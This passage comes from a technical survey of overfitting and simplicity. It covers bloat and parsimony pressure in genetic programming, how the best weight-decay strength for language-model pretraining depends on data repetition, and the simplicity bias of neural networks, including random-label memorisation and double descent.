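Wolpert (1993), in *On Overfitting Avoidance as Bias*, proved Schaffer's contentions correct but warned that some of the experiments need careful interpretation. An earlier paper by Schaffer, *Sparse Data and the Effect of Overfitting Avoidance in Decision Tree Induction*, identifies one practical sign of trouble as having little data relative to the complexity of the true relationship. With only five examples, C4.5 or CART can't grow a tree with more than five leaves. If the true relationship needs fifty leaves, even the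 full tree underfits, and pruning can only make it smaller.

Pruning is still a reasonable default. People who set up a prediction task usually pick attributes they expect to matter, as Webb notes, and this tends to make the true relationship simple in terms of those attributes. The results for most of his 13 data sets resembled the first two rows of the table.

### Genetic programming and bloat

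Genetic programming usually represents each program as a tree, with functions such as + and cos at the internal nodes and variables or constants at the leaves. It scores a population of programs on training examples, favours the better ones as parents, and makes new programs by swapping parts between parents (crossover) or changing parts at random (mutation). When the programs are formulas fitted to numerical data, this is called symbolic regression. Unlike ridge regression, symbolic regression has to find the form of the equation as well as its constants.

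After a number of generations, the programs tend to keep growing while their scores barely improve. This is called bloat, which *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (Lissovoi and Oliveto, 2019) defines, quoting another source, as "program growth without (significant) return in terms of fitness". *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (Dabhi and Chaudhary, 2012) lists five theories of its cause and reports no consensus among them. One is that useless code protects a program's score from crossover. In x + 0 × (a long expression), crossover inside the long expression doesn't change the output, so the offspring keep their parent's score. Another is that any function can be written as many more long programs than short ones, so once the search stops finding improvements, it drifts towards long programs.

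Bloated programs are slow to run and hard to read, and changes to their useless parts waste effort. But bloat is not in itself overfitting, since x + 0 × (a long expression) makes the same predictions as x. Dabhi and Chaudhary cite work showing that removing one does not necessarily remove the other.

The main forms of parsimony pressure are:

- Linear penalty: the system selects on accuracy − c × size, where c is a fixed price per node.
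- Tie-breaking: the more accurate program wins, and size decides only between programs with equal scores. Researchers call this lexicographic parsimony pressure.
- Two-objective selection: the system keeps any program unless another is at least as good on both accuracy and size and better on one of them.
- Adaptive coefficient: the system uses a linear penalty but recalculates c during the run, as Poli and McPhee proposed in 2008.

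Like λ, a fixed c can be too low or too high. Dabhi and Chaudhary note that the right value depends on the problem.

### How a penalty can block the search

Suppose a 5-node program has an accuracy of 70% and a 25-node program would reach 85%. The search can get from one to the other only through a 15-node program, which is half-finished and scores 72%. Subtracting c for each node gives these selection scores:

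| Program | Accuracy | c = 0.001 | c = 0.005 | c = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nodes | 70% | 0.695 | 0.675 | **0.660** |
| 15 nodes | 72% | 0.705 | 0.645 | 0.600 |
| 25 nodes | 85% | **0.825** | **0.725** | 0.650 |

At c = 0.001, each larger program scores better than the one before it, even after the penalty. At c = 0.008, the penalty makes the small program the best of the three. At c = 0.005, the 25-node program would still score best by a wide margin if it existed, but the 15-node program scores worse than the small one and dies out before anything can develop from it.

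Larger programs can die out fast when a size penalty lowers their scores. A common selection method draws two programs at random and copies the better one. Suppose 15-node programs make up 10% of the population, and all the others have five nodes and score better. A 15-node program gets copied only when both draws pick one, which happens 1% of the time. A generation later, that falls to 0.01%. Mutation and crossover can create new 15-node programs, and a lucky crossover can skip this intermediate stage, but selection works against both.

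In this example, the penalty changes which program scores best when c exceeds 0.15/20 = 0.0075, but it keeps the search from reaching the larger program once c exceeds 0.02/10 = 0.002. Between these values, the final scores would not reveal a problem with the penalty, because the population would just appear to have settled on a small program. Pruning a tree after growing it avoids this problem, since the large tree already exists when the learner starts penalising leaves.

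The other forms of pressure handle the example better. With tie-breaking, the 15-node program wins because 72% is more than 70%. With two-objective selection, all three programs survive, since each larger one is more accurate. The adaptive coefficient needs a short calculation. When programs reproduce in proportion to their scores, average size tends to change in proportion to the covariance between size and score. Setting this covariance to zero gives

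c = covariance of size and accuracy / variance of size

which is the slope of the straight line that best predicts accuracy from size. If the population contains only the 5-node and 15-node programs, the slope is 0.02/10 = 0.002, and both kinds score exactly 0.69. The intermediate program gains no ground but does not die out. Now suppose that one program in a hundred reaches 25 nodes and 85%, while the rest split almost evenly between the other two sizes. The coefficient rises to about 0.0026, and the new program scores 0.78 against 0.69 and 0.68 for the others, so it can spread.

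On some problems, the search has no series of gradual improvements to follow, even without a size penalty. Lissovoi and Oliveto review proofs that a simple form of genetic programming efficiently finds rules of the form "all of these inputs are true" but cannot efficiently find the odd-number rule. Knowing four of the five inputs in that rule does not help predict the output, so half-finished programs are no more accurate than trivial ones. Any size penalty then makes them score worse than the trivial ones.

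### What parsimony pressure did in experiments

If a penalty sometimes blocks the search completely and otherwise works well, its average result hides both outcomes. In experiments published in 1998, poor averages under a size penalty came from "failed" populations, which obscured the success of others under the same penalty. The relationship between size and performance within a population partly indicated whether it would fail or succeed. The adaptive coefficient responds to this same relationship.

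The difference matters when choosing a penalty. For example, if 80 of 100 runs with the penalty reach 90% and the other 20 get stuck at 50%, the average is 82%. A method that always reaches 85% has a higher average, but someone who has time for several runs and can check them on separate data would do better with the penalty.

In 2006, Gagné, Schoenauer and colleagues, in *Genetic Programming, Validation Sets, and Parsimony Pressure*, tested the mildest form, tie-breaking, on six classification problems. They also tried holding back a third of the training data as a validation set, which they used to choose among the most accurate programs of each size. Each set-up had a population of 1,000 programs, ran for 100 generations, and started afresh 100 times. The middle columns show the average error on test data:

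| Data set | No pressure | Tie-breaking | Validation | Both | Mean size, tie-breaking | Mean size, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 3.4% | 3.5% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 22 | 6.5 |
| Contraceptive choice | 31.2% | 31.7% | 32.5% | 32.1% | 152 | 64 |
| German credit | 29.3% | 29.1% | 29.5% | 29.6% | 142 | 55 |
| Radar signals | 10.5% | 10.1% | 11.3% | 11.0% | 84 | 42 |
| Diabetes | 25.2% | 24.7% | 25.2% | 25.1% | 100 | 28 |
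| Spam | 13.6% | 14.2% | 13.9% | 13.9% | 141 | 109 |

On the breast-cancer data, using both techniques reduced the average program size from 83 nodes to 6.5 and the amount of computation by 85%, while test error stayed at about 3.3%. But error on new data did not improve much on any data set, and with both techniques it was slightly higher on four of the six. Gagné and colleagues concluded that no approach was clearly more accurate than the others.

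The radar data show why smaller programs did not help. With both techniques, training error rose from 4.1% to 7.7% and test error from 10.5% to 11.0%. The generalisation gap roughly halved, so the programs overfit less, but they lost about as much real pattern as noise. Some of that loss may have occurred because the validation set left less data for the search. Tie-breaking alone used all the data and had the lowest error on three of the six problems.

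Tie-breaking also works only when programs have equal scores. On the breast-cancer data, where most programs soon classify nearly everything correctly, it cut the average program size by almost three-quarters. On the credit data, it cut the average by only about a fifth, from 175 nodes to 142. In symbolic regression, where scores are real numbers, exact ties between programs that behave differently are rare, so tie-breaking mostly removes useless code.

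Stronger pressure towards simplicity can do more harm. Gagné and colleagues cite a 1999 paper by Cavaretta and Chellapilla, who found that a bias towards low complexity increased error on new data in some circumstances. Sambo, Azad and colleagues (2021) found in *Evolving Simple and Accurate Symbolic Regression Models via Asynchronous Parallel Computing* that, on six symbolic regression problems, an effective method of bloat control produced simpler formulas that were less accurate on test data.

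Sambo and colleagues instead measure complexity by how long a formula takes to evaluate. In their method, programs race to finish evaluation and can breed as soon as they do, which gives quick programs a head start, though selection still depends on accuracy. This produced more accurate formulas than standard genetic programming and bloat control on all six problems. The measure of complexity explains only part of the gain. Ordinary bloat-control methods worked better with evaluation time than with size, but not as well as the race, which also allowed more complex formulas. Its gentler pressure towards simplicity probably accounts for some of the gain.

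### Size and stability in symbolic regression

Size is a particularly poor measure of complexity for formulas. Sambo and colleagues compare 9x + 6x + 3x + 2x + x with sin(x). The first is much longer, but its graph is a straight line. sin(9x) is the same size as sin(2x) but oscillates much faster. Researchers have instead tried penalising the complexity of the curve's shape, measured for example by the degree of the polynomial needed to approximate it. According to Sambo and colleagues, that measure led to better predictions on new data than bloat control did, but lowering a simpler measure based on slopes did not reliably reduce overfitting.

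A recent theorem separates the two kinds of complexity. Nomura, Hamano and Ono (2026), in *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming*, consider all formulas with at most s nodes and a depth of at most D, fitted to m examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every such formula satisfies

true error ≤ training error + C₁RG√(s/m) + C₂B√(ln N / m) + C₃√(ln(1/δ) / m)

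Here N is the number of possible formula structures, B is the largest value a prediction can take, R limits the size of the adjustable constants, and G is how much a prediction can change when those constants change. C₁, C₂ and C₃ are fixed numbers. The second term on the right is the penalty for fitting the constants. The third is the penalty for choosing a structure and works like the code length in the Occam bound.

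Limits on size and depth both reduce N, but limiting size reduces it far more. With seven operators and five variables, Nomura and colleagues' formula makes ln N grow by about 5.1 per node at a depth limit of 17 and by about 4.9 at a limit of 5. Reducing the depth limit from 17 to 5 therefore lowers the growth per node by less than 4%, while halving the size limit halves ln N. The bound is a loose guarantee. For 25 nodes and m = 1,000 examples, √(ln N / m) is already 0.36, when the worst possible error is 1. Nomura and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be conservative.

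Strictly, the theorem covers limits on size, not penalties. If the limit is 200 nodes and parsimony pressure produces a 10-node formula, the bound is still calculated for 200 nodes. Nomura and colleagues reasonably call the pressure a proxy for a smaller limit, but a guarantee for formulas found this way would have to divide δ among the different sizes in advance, as structural risk minimisation does.

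The constant-fitting term explains why a short formula can still be risky. Nomura and colleagues give the example exp(exp(cx)). At x = 2, raising c from 1.00 to 1.01 increases the output by 16%, whereas raising both c and d from 1.00 to 1.01 in the longer formula sin(cx) + dx increases its output by 0.4%. A size penalty would favour the first formula, even though small errors in its constant can cause large errors in its predictions.

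Parsimony pressure and depth limits remain standard in symbolic regression, though Nomura and colleagues note that people usually justify them by experience rather than by a unified theory. Some systems also use interval arithmetic to reject formulas that could divide by zero or grow without bound within the range of the inputs, and many tune the constants in each candidate with a separate optimiser. Tuning the constants helps with the blocking problem, because a half-finished formula with well-fitted constants scores closer to its potential and is more likely to survive a size penalty.

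Exhaustive symbolic regression avoids evolutionary search by trying every formula up to a chosen size. It ranks the formulas by description length, with separate terms for the structure and the constants. The penalty can't block the search, because every formula is tried, but the number of formulas grows so quickly with size that the method works only for short ones. For longer formulas, the evidence favours tie-breaking or two-objective selection over a large fixed penalty per node. Two-objective selection also gives users formulas of different sizes, so they can decide after the search how much accuracy to give up for simplicity.

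## Weight decay in language models: how the best strength depends on the data

Weight decay is the ridge penalty applied to the weights of a neural network, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Engineers who train language models have mostly set its strength by habit. Recent experiments suggest that the usual value is far too low when a model trains repeatedly on a small amount of text, but about right when text is plentiful.

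A language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. All losses below are for text held back from training, unless stated otherwise.

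### How weight decay works

Training consists of many small steps, each based on a batch of text. With weight decay, a step of plain gradient descent is

new weights = (1 − learning rate × λ) × old weights − learning rate × gradient

Each training step moves the weights against the gradient, the direction in which the loss on the batch rises fastest, and the learning rate sets how far. Weight decay also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This is equivalent to adding a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of squared weights to the loss, where λ is the decay strength, because the derivative of that penalty is λ times the weights. Language models usually train with AdamW, which rescales the gradient for each weight but not the decay, so the equivalence holds only approximately. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) note in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that λ = 0.1 has become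 a kind of default.

With a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 0.1, a weight that receives no gradient from the data takes about 6,900 steps to halve. With λ = 3.2, it takes about 220. A weight can therefore stay large only if gradients from the data keep counteracting the decay. Common patterns produce such gradients in almost every batch, while a coincidence in one passage produces them only when the model trains on that passage again. This is one reason to interpret weight decay as a preference for simple functions. Another is that smaller weights tend to make a network's output change less steeply with its input.

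### Does weight decay really make the function simpler?

D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, argue that weight decay mostly works in another way. They trained image classifiers with many passes over the same images. Weight decay lowered the error on new images, but the networks could still fit every training image, so it had not removed their ability to memorise. Runs with different initial learning rates ended with the same training loss and the same sum of squared weights, and therefore the same penalised total, but their errors on new images differed. The penalised total therefore can't explain which network predicted best.

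D'Angelo and colleagues argue that weight decay changes the path of training. Once a classifier gets every training example right, it can lower its loss further by scaling up its weights. Weight decay prevents this, so the loss stays above zero and the random choice of batches keeps disturbing the weights. They conjecture that these disturbances steer the network towards functions that change little when its weights change slightly. Measurements on image classifiers fit this account. The product of the learning rate and λ largely determined the error, which was lowest when the product was about 0.005 and rose on either side. On this account, weight decay still favours a kind of simplicity, but it is low sensitivity to weight changes rather than the small weights that the penalty directly favours.

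When a language model sees each token only once, it has little chance to overfit. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a model with 124 million weights almost entirely on fresh text and found that weight decay lowered even its training loss. They matched this model's whole training curve without using weight decay by changing the learning rate over time. But in low-precision arithmetic, training without weight decay sometimes broke down. When nearly all the text is fresh, weight decay helps with optimisation, so its success there is not evidence for Occam's razor.

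Their abstract goes further, stating that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", though their conclusion softens this to "seldom". *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (2026) reports that weight decay also affects training itself by slowing the rise in the curvature of the loss surface, with further effects that depend on the type of network. These findings mean that the sum of squared weights is an unreliable measure of how simple a network is, but they don't make weight decay less useful against overfitting on repeated text.

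### Reusing 200 million tokens

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how to train the best model from a fixed amount of text with unlimited computing power. They trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. With the weight decay strength λ at 0.1, too many passes over the text made the loss rise. Making the model about ten times larger lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million one, even with the learning rate and number of passes tuned for each size.

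They then tuned λ as well, doubling or halving it until neither change helped:

| Parameters | Best λ | Passes over the text | Learning rate | Shrinkage per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 | 0.003 | 0.24% |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 | 0.003 | 0.48% |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 | 0.001 | 0.32% |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 | 0.001 | 0.32% |

The last column is λ times the run's highest learning rate. At these settings, the loss fell with every increase in model size and stayed close to the curve 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions. Doubling the size therefore roughly halves the gap between the loss and 3.43, the predicted loss of an infinitely large model. Kim and colleagues estimate that the usual recipe would need 2.09 times as much text to match their 1.4-billion-parameter model. When they used the smallest model's λ of 0.8 for every size, the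 loss no longer fell steadily as size increased.

At the batch size used, one pass over the text took about 760 steps. At the 1.4-billion-parameter model's highest learning rate, λ = 3.2 removes about 91% of a passage's direct contribution to the weights before the model sees the passage again, while the usual λ = 0.1 removes only 7%. This estimate ignores how the updates interact, but it suggests why the usual value let memorised details build up from one pass to the next.

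The last column of the table also complicates the claim that larger models need stronger weight decay. From the smallest model to the largest, λ rises fourfold but the learning rate falls by two-thirds, so their product, the shrinkage per step, rises by only a third. It is highest for the 300-million-parameter model. If this product matters most, as it did in D'Angelo and colleagues' image classifiers, the best strength depends on model size much less than the λ values alone suggest.

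Other experiments confirm that the default is too weak for repeated text. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reports that 0.1 did not prevent overfitting, and that results improved steadily as λ was raised to 0.3 and then 0.5. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), Xu, Wu and colleagues trained a model of 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens. With strong, tuned weight decay, its loss fell from 3.88 to 3.42 and its perplexity from 48 to 31. They also retuned the learning rate and number of passes, so weight decay may not account for the whole gain.

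Xu and colleagues also found that adding a second training task improved on tuned weight decay alone. In this task, the model predicted the next token after random parts of the text had been hidden. Adding it lowered the loss by a further 0.006 for a 72-million-parameter model and by 0.03 for a 1.4-billion-parameter model. Hiding words makes a memorised passage harder to recognise, whereas weight decay favours small weights in general and does not target memorised passages.

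### More text, and more models

Kim and colleagues repeated their search with up to 1.6 billion tokens. For a given model size, the best λ fell as they added text. When they increased text and model size in proportion, the best λ stayed near 0.8. This pattern resembles the ridge optimum, which is higher when there are more parameters to estimate, although the ridge formula doesn't apply directly to networks trained this way.

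Another experiment fits the same pattern. Kim and colleagues used trained models to generate new text, then trained a fresh 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of real and generated text. The best λ was 0.1, compared with 1.6 for a model of the same size trained on the real text alone. The generated text was new to the model, so it probably reduced overfitting and left less need for weight decay.

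The best λ also depends on whether a model is used alone or in an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged. Kim and colleagues trained the members of each ensemble on the same text with different random starting points and data orders. In nearly every case they tested, ensembles did best when each member had half the λ and twice as many passes over the text as were best for a single model. For 300-million-parameter models, this change lowered the predicted loss of a very large ensemble from 3.34 to 3.27. The one exception was the 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens, where halving λ did not help.

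Averaging the predictions of several models reduces the errors that differ between them but not the errors they share. Suppose a model trained with strong weight decay has 0.30 of shared error and 0.10 of individual error, while one trained with weaker weight decay has 0.22 and 0.20. A single model does better with strong weight decay, with a total error of 0.40 against 0.42. If the individual errors are independent, averaging five models cuts them to a fifth, and the total becomes 0.32 with strong weight decay and 0.26 with weaker weight decay. Averaging removes some of the error from overfitting that weight decay would prevent in a single model, so the members of an ensemble can be more complex. Kim and colleagues suggest, as a related reason, that members that overfit more may learn different features of the data.

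### A formula for the cost of repetition

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured this overfitting separately from other sources of loss. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many small training runs, that predicts loss from the size of the model and the amount of text. The simplest version of theirs is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

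Here N is the number of parameters, U is the number of different tokens in the training text, and R is the number of extra passes after the first. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. The four terms are:

- Floor, E: the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited fresh text.
- Model size, A/N^α: the cost of having too few parameters, which shrinks as the model grows.
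- Amount of training, B/(U × (1 + R))^β: the cost of training on too few tokens. Repeated tokens count in full here.
- Overfitting, P × R × N/U: the harm from repetition, which grows with the number of extra passes and with the number of parameters per token. It is zero when R = 0.

The first three terms are the Chinchilla law, a standard formula from 2022 that assumes every token is new. Lovelace and colleagues fitted them to single-pass runs and then fitted the last term to runs with up to 16 passes. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%, from 0.0231 to 0.0071. A more accurate version replaces the last term with P × R^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ. At λ = 0.1, δ is about 1.7, so each extra pass adds more to the predicted loss than the one before.

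With the fitted constants, this version gives the following losses for a 250-million-parameter model and 250 million different tokens (totals may differ slightly because of rounding):

| Passes | λ | Floor | Model size | Amount of training | Overfitting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.84 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 3.23 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.05 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 3.27 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 1.84 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 3.13 |
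| 8 | 1.0 | 2.05 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 3.15 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 1.84 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 3.29 |
| 16 | 1.0 | 2.05 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 3.11 |

Going from 8 passes to 16 raises the loss with λ = 0.1 but still lowers it with λ = 1.0. With λ = 0.1, the added overfitting outweighs the benefit of the extra training. The floor is 0.21 higher with strong weight decay on the same text, so it must include some error that is caused by the weight decay and that more data would not remove. Lovelace and colleagues describe the floor as the unpredictability of language itself, which would be the same in both cases.

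In an earlier law, published by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues in 2023, repeated tokens become less and less useful but never harmful. Its simpler form explained only 58% of the variation in loss among Lovelace and colleagues' repeated-data runs at λ = 0.1, but 95% at λ = 1.0. Strong weight decay seems to prevent most of the harm from repetition, without making the extra repeats useful.

### When does stronger weight decay pay off?

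When models saw each token only once, Lovelace and colleagues found that a weight decay of λ = 1.0 gave a higher loss than 0.1 at every computing budget, with the best model size for each. By their formula, the stronger setting raises the loss of a 250-million-parameter model trained once on 5 billion tokens by about 0.14.

That result doesn't hold in general. Han and colleagues also trained models in a single pass. With 20 tokens per parameter, as in the example above, they found that the best λ was 0.5 or 0.6 for models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and 1.0 for a model of 4 billion. A λ of 0.1 was better than the larger values they tried only with 140 tokens per parameter. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) likewise found no benefit from weight decay for 1-billion-parameter models in a single pass over 96 billion tokens. The results at 20 tokens per parameter may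 disagree because Lovelace and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.0002 throughout, so they may not have found the best loss for each λ.

Repetition changes the balance. With 250 million different tokens, Lovelace and colleagues' formula predicts that λ = 1.0 overtakes 0.1 at a budget of about 3.2 × 10^18 arithmetic operations. They tested this by training the model size and number of passes that the formula recommended for each setting:

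| Operations | λ = 0.1 | Perplexity | λ = 1.0 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^18 | 350 million, 6 passes | 23.4 | 350 million, 6 passes | 22.9 |
| 5 × 10^18 | 700 million, 5 passes | 22.9 | 550 million, 6 passes | 21.7 |
| 10^19 | 3 billion, 2 passes | 23.1 | 1 billion, 6 passes | 20.3 |

Strong weight decay was already slightly ahead just below the predicted crossing, so the prediction was close but slightly too high. The two models in the last row differ in size and number of passes as well as in λ, so that row compares whole training recipes. The λ = 0.1 recipe was also a poor one, with a worse perplexity than the 22.9 that the same λ had achieved with half the computation. Strong weight decay still has a clear advantage over that better result.

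Lovelace and colleagues fitted the formula for four values of λ. The last three columns show the number of operations at which each value is predicted to overtake the one above it, for three amounts of text:

| λ | Overfitting coefficient P | Floor E | 100 million tokens | 200 million tokens | 400 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0231 | 1.84 | – | – | – |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 1.91 | 3.5 × 10^17 | 9.0 × 10^17 | 2.7 × 10^18 |
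| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 2.05 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 3.8 × 10^18 | 1.4 × 10^19 |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 2.79 | 3.0 × 10^18 | 1.6 × 10^19 | not in the range studied |

At λ = 3.0 there is almost no overfitting, but the loss floor is nearly one unit higher than at λ = 0.1. This tradeoff is worthwhile only when text is very scarce relative to computing power. With four times as much text, the compute budget at which λ = 1.0 becomes the best choice is about 13 times larger.

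These values of λ are not directly comparable with Kim and colleagues'. With a learning rate of 0.0002, λ = 1.0 shrinks the weights by 0.02% per step. Lovelace and colleagues also used smaller batches, so they took about four times as many steps over the same text. Even after accounting for the extra steps, Kim and colleagues' best settings shrank the weights three to six times as much per token. Anyone who copies a λ from one of these studies needs to copy its learning rate and batch size too.

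### Do larger models need stronger weight decay?

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on repeated text. They ran the full search over weight decay strength λ, from 0.1 to 1.6, only for the 30-million and 370-million-parameter models. More repetition required stronger weight decay, "especially for small models", and with many passes the 30-million-parameter model needed a λ as high as 1.6. They describe this as consistent with the finding by Kim and colleagues that the best λ rises with model size.

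The two studies agree about repetition, but their findings on model size come from different comparisons. Kim and colleagues found that the best λ rose with model size when they kept the text fixed, so that larger models had fewer tokens per parameter. Qin and colleagues compared models at the same number of tokens per parameter, so the larger model had about 12 times as much text. Under that condition, Kim and colleagues found that the best λ hardly changed with size, whereas Qin and colleagues found that it was higher for the smaller model. The disagreement is modest, and two model sizes are too few to settle it. The highest value Qin and colleagues tried was 1.6, so the best λ for the small model could be higher still.

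The number of training steps might explain the difference. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, studied the quantity

batch size / (learning rate × λ × number of training tokens)

which is roughly the fraction of the training run over which the weights retain past updates. They found that its best value depends on the number of tokens per parameter. If two models have the same number of tokens per parameter, the smaller one trains on less text and takes fewer steps, so with the same batch size and learning rate it needs a larger λ to reach the same value. Qin and colleagues used large batches, and at 20 tokens per parameter their 30-million model would take fewer than 300 steps per pass, compared with about 3,500 for the 370-million one. However, this explanation doesn't account for Kim and colleagues' steady 0.8, and testing it would require varying model size, text and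 batch size separately.

### How far the results extend

All these experiments are small by current standards. Kim and colleagues' largest model had 1.4 billion parameters. Lovelace and colleagues fitted their formula to models of up to about 1 billion parameters and trained a few larger ones as checks, but they say they can't confirm that the exponents hold at the scales used in practice. Kim and colleagues note that developers now often train on around 2,000 tokens per parameter to make models cheaper to run. Kim and colleagues' largest model had one token for every seven parameters, so a λ of 3.2 is a poor guide for training with that much data per parameter.

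Strong weight decay doesn't always help, even when text is limited. When Kim and colleagues continued training a 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, strong weight decay brought no benefit. The model had already learned from much more text than that, so there may have been less overfitting to prevent.

Choosing λ by the loss at the end of this first stage of training can also lead to a worse final model. Han and colleagues trained their models further on reasoning tasks and found that the λ that gave the best final results was equal to or higher than the one that gave the lowest first-stage loss. For the 1-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, a λ of 0.1 gave the lowest first-stage loss, but 0.3 gave the best results on the reasoning tasks.

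## The preference for simple functions built into neural networks

Many neural networks predict well without weight decay or any other explicit penalty on complexity, though weight decay can improve their predictions. They can also fit almost any set of labels, so limits on the hypothesis class do not explain their success. The main proposed explanation is a simplicity bias, which means that networks tend to learn simple functions out of the many that fit the training data. A function here means a network's outputs for all possible inputs, whatever weights produce them.

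### Networks that memorise random labels

Zhang and colleagues (2017) trained popular neural networks on a standard set of images whose labels they had replaced with random ones. The networks fitted the training labels almost perfectly, but their error on new images was high because the random labels had no relation to the images. When trained on the real labels, the same networks had low error on both the training images and new ones.

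Capacity bounds give no useful guarantee for a class this flexible. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the random labels also count against the idea that training reaches only a small, simple part of the class. If it did, the generalisation gap, the difference between training error and error on new images, would be small. Random labels make a high error on new images unavoidable, so the training error would have been high too, but it was close to zero.

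Zhang and colleagues also switched off weight decay, data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and dropout (disabling random parts of the network during training), which are three common safeguards against overfitting. Error on new images rose only slightly. With the safeguards on, most networks still fitted the random labels very closely.

Fitting every training example exactly is called interpolation. When labels are noisy, no bound can guarantee a small generalisation gap for a hypothesis that interpolates. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, even the best possible rule disagrees with 10% of new labels. An interpolating hypothesis has zero training error, so its gap is at least 10 percentage points, however much data there is.

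### Double descent

Belkin and colleagues (2019) measured how error on new data changes as the hypothesis class grows, and found a pattern called double descent. For neural networks, decision trees and ensembles, the error first fell and then rose, as the classical account predicts. It peaked near the interpolation threshold, where the class is just large enough to fit all the training data, then fell again in still larger classes, sometimes below its first minimum.

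Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose there are 100 training examples, the noise has a variance of 1, and the predictors are uncorrelated and normally distributed. With p predictors, fitting the noise adds p/(99 − p) to the expected squared error on new data when p is at most 98. When p is at least 102, the minimum-norm solution fits every example, and the noise adds 100/(p − 101):

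| Predictors | Error added by fitting the noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

With 100 predictors, only one set of coefficients fits all 100 examples, and it often contains huge values that cancel out on those examples but not on new ones. With 1,000 predictors, infinitely many sets fit. The one with the smallest coefficients spreads the noise across many small values, but it also recovers only a tenth of each true coefficient on average. The second descent goes below the first minimum only if the signal is also favourable, for example if it lies mostly in the directions where the predictors vary most.

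Larger classes can therefore contain simpler perfect fits. Suppose a single training example has an outcome of 1, and every predictor equals 1. With one predictor, the coefficient must be 1. With four predictors, each coefficient can be ¼, and the sum of squared coefficients falls from 1 to ¼. Zhang and colleagues showed that, for linear models, gradient descent finds the minimum-norm solution without a penalty. If the weights start at zero, each step moves them only in directions that change the predictions on training examples, so they never gain a component that would increase the norm without affecting the fit.

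This preference applies only among hypotheses that fit the training data perfectly, so unlike a penalty with strength λ, it doesn't reduce training accuracy. In a 2021 analysis that Sterkenburg and colleagues review, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin split the fitted function into a simple part that predicts well and a "spiky" part that fits the noise at the training points and hardly affects predictions elsewhere.

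Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) dispute that double descent breaks the classical pattern. They argue that, for several non-neural methods, the second descent results from a poor way of counting parameters. They instead use an effective count, which measures how strongly a model's predictions respond to the training outcomes. In the earlier ridge example with 20 predictors, a penalty of 100 halved every coefficient, so the effective number of parameters was 10. When Curth and colleagues plotted error against an effective count, the curve had the classical U shape. Their result is a good reason not to treat a large raw parameter count as evidence of complexity, but they did not test deep neural networks.

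### What random weights compute

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured the simplicity bias directly in networks with seven yes/no inputs and one yes/no output. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such functions. The networks had ten layers of 40 units, enough to represent every such function. Mingard and colleagues drew random weights 100 million times, without training, and recorded the function each draw produced. They call the probability that a draw produces a function f the prior probability of f, written P(f).

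They measured complexity with a method based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which reads a string from left to right and counts the new patterns it meets. A string of 128 zeros scores very low, and the results of 128 coin tosses score high. As earlier work by Valle-Pérez and colleagues had found, the probability of a function has a ceiling that falls exponentially with its complexity K:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK + b)

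where a and b are constants. The number of functions with complexity K grows at the same time, roughly as 2^K. If a = 1, the two effects cancel, and a random draw is about as likely to produce a complex function as a simple one. This is close to what Mingard and colleagues saw at ordinary settings.

A slightly weaker bias gives a very different result. If P(f) were proportional to 2^(−0.8K), each function with K = 20 would still be about 2^64 times as probable as each one with K = 100. But there are 2^80 times as many functions with K = 100, so as a group they would be about 65,000 times as probable as the group with K = 20.

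### Weakening the bias

To find out whether this bias affects learning, Mingard and colleagues needed to change it without changing the architecture. They used tanh units, which squash their input into the range from −1 to 1. When the initial weights have a scale of 1, similar inputs usually stay similar as they pass through the layers. At a scale of 8, small differences grow, so changing one input can have an unpredictable effect on the output. (Networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, keep nearly the same bias at any scale.)

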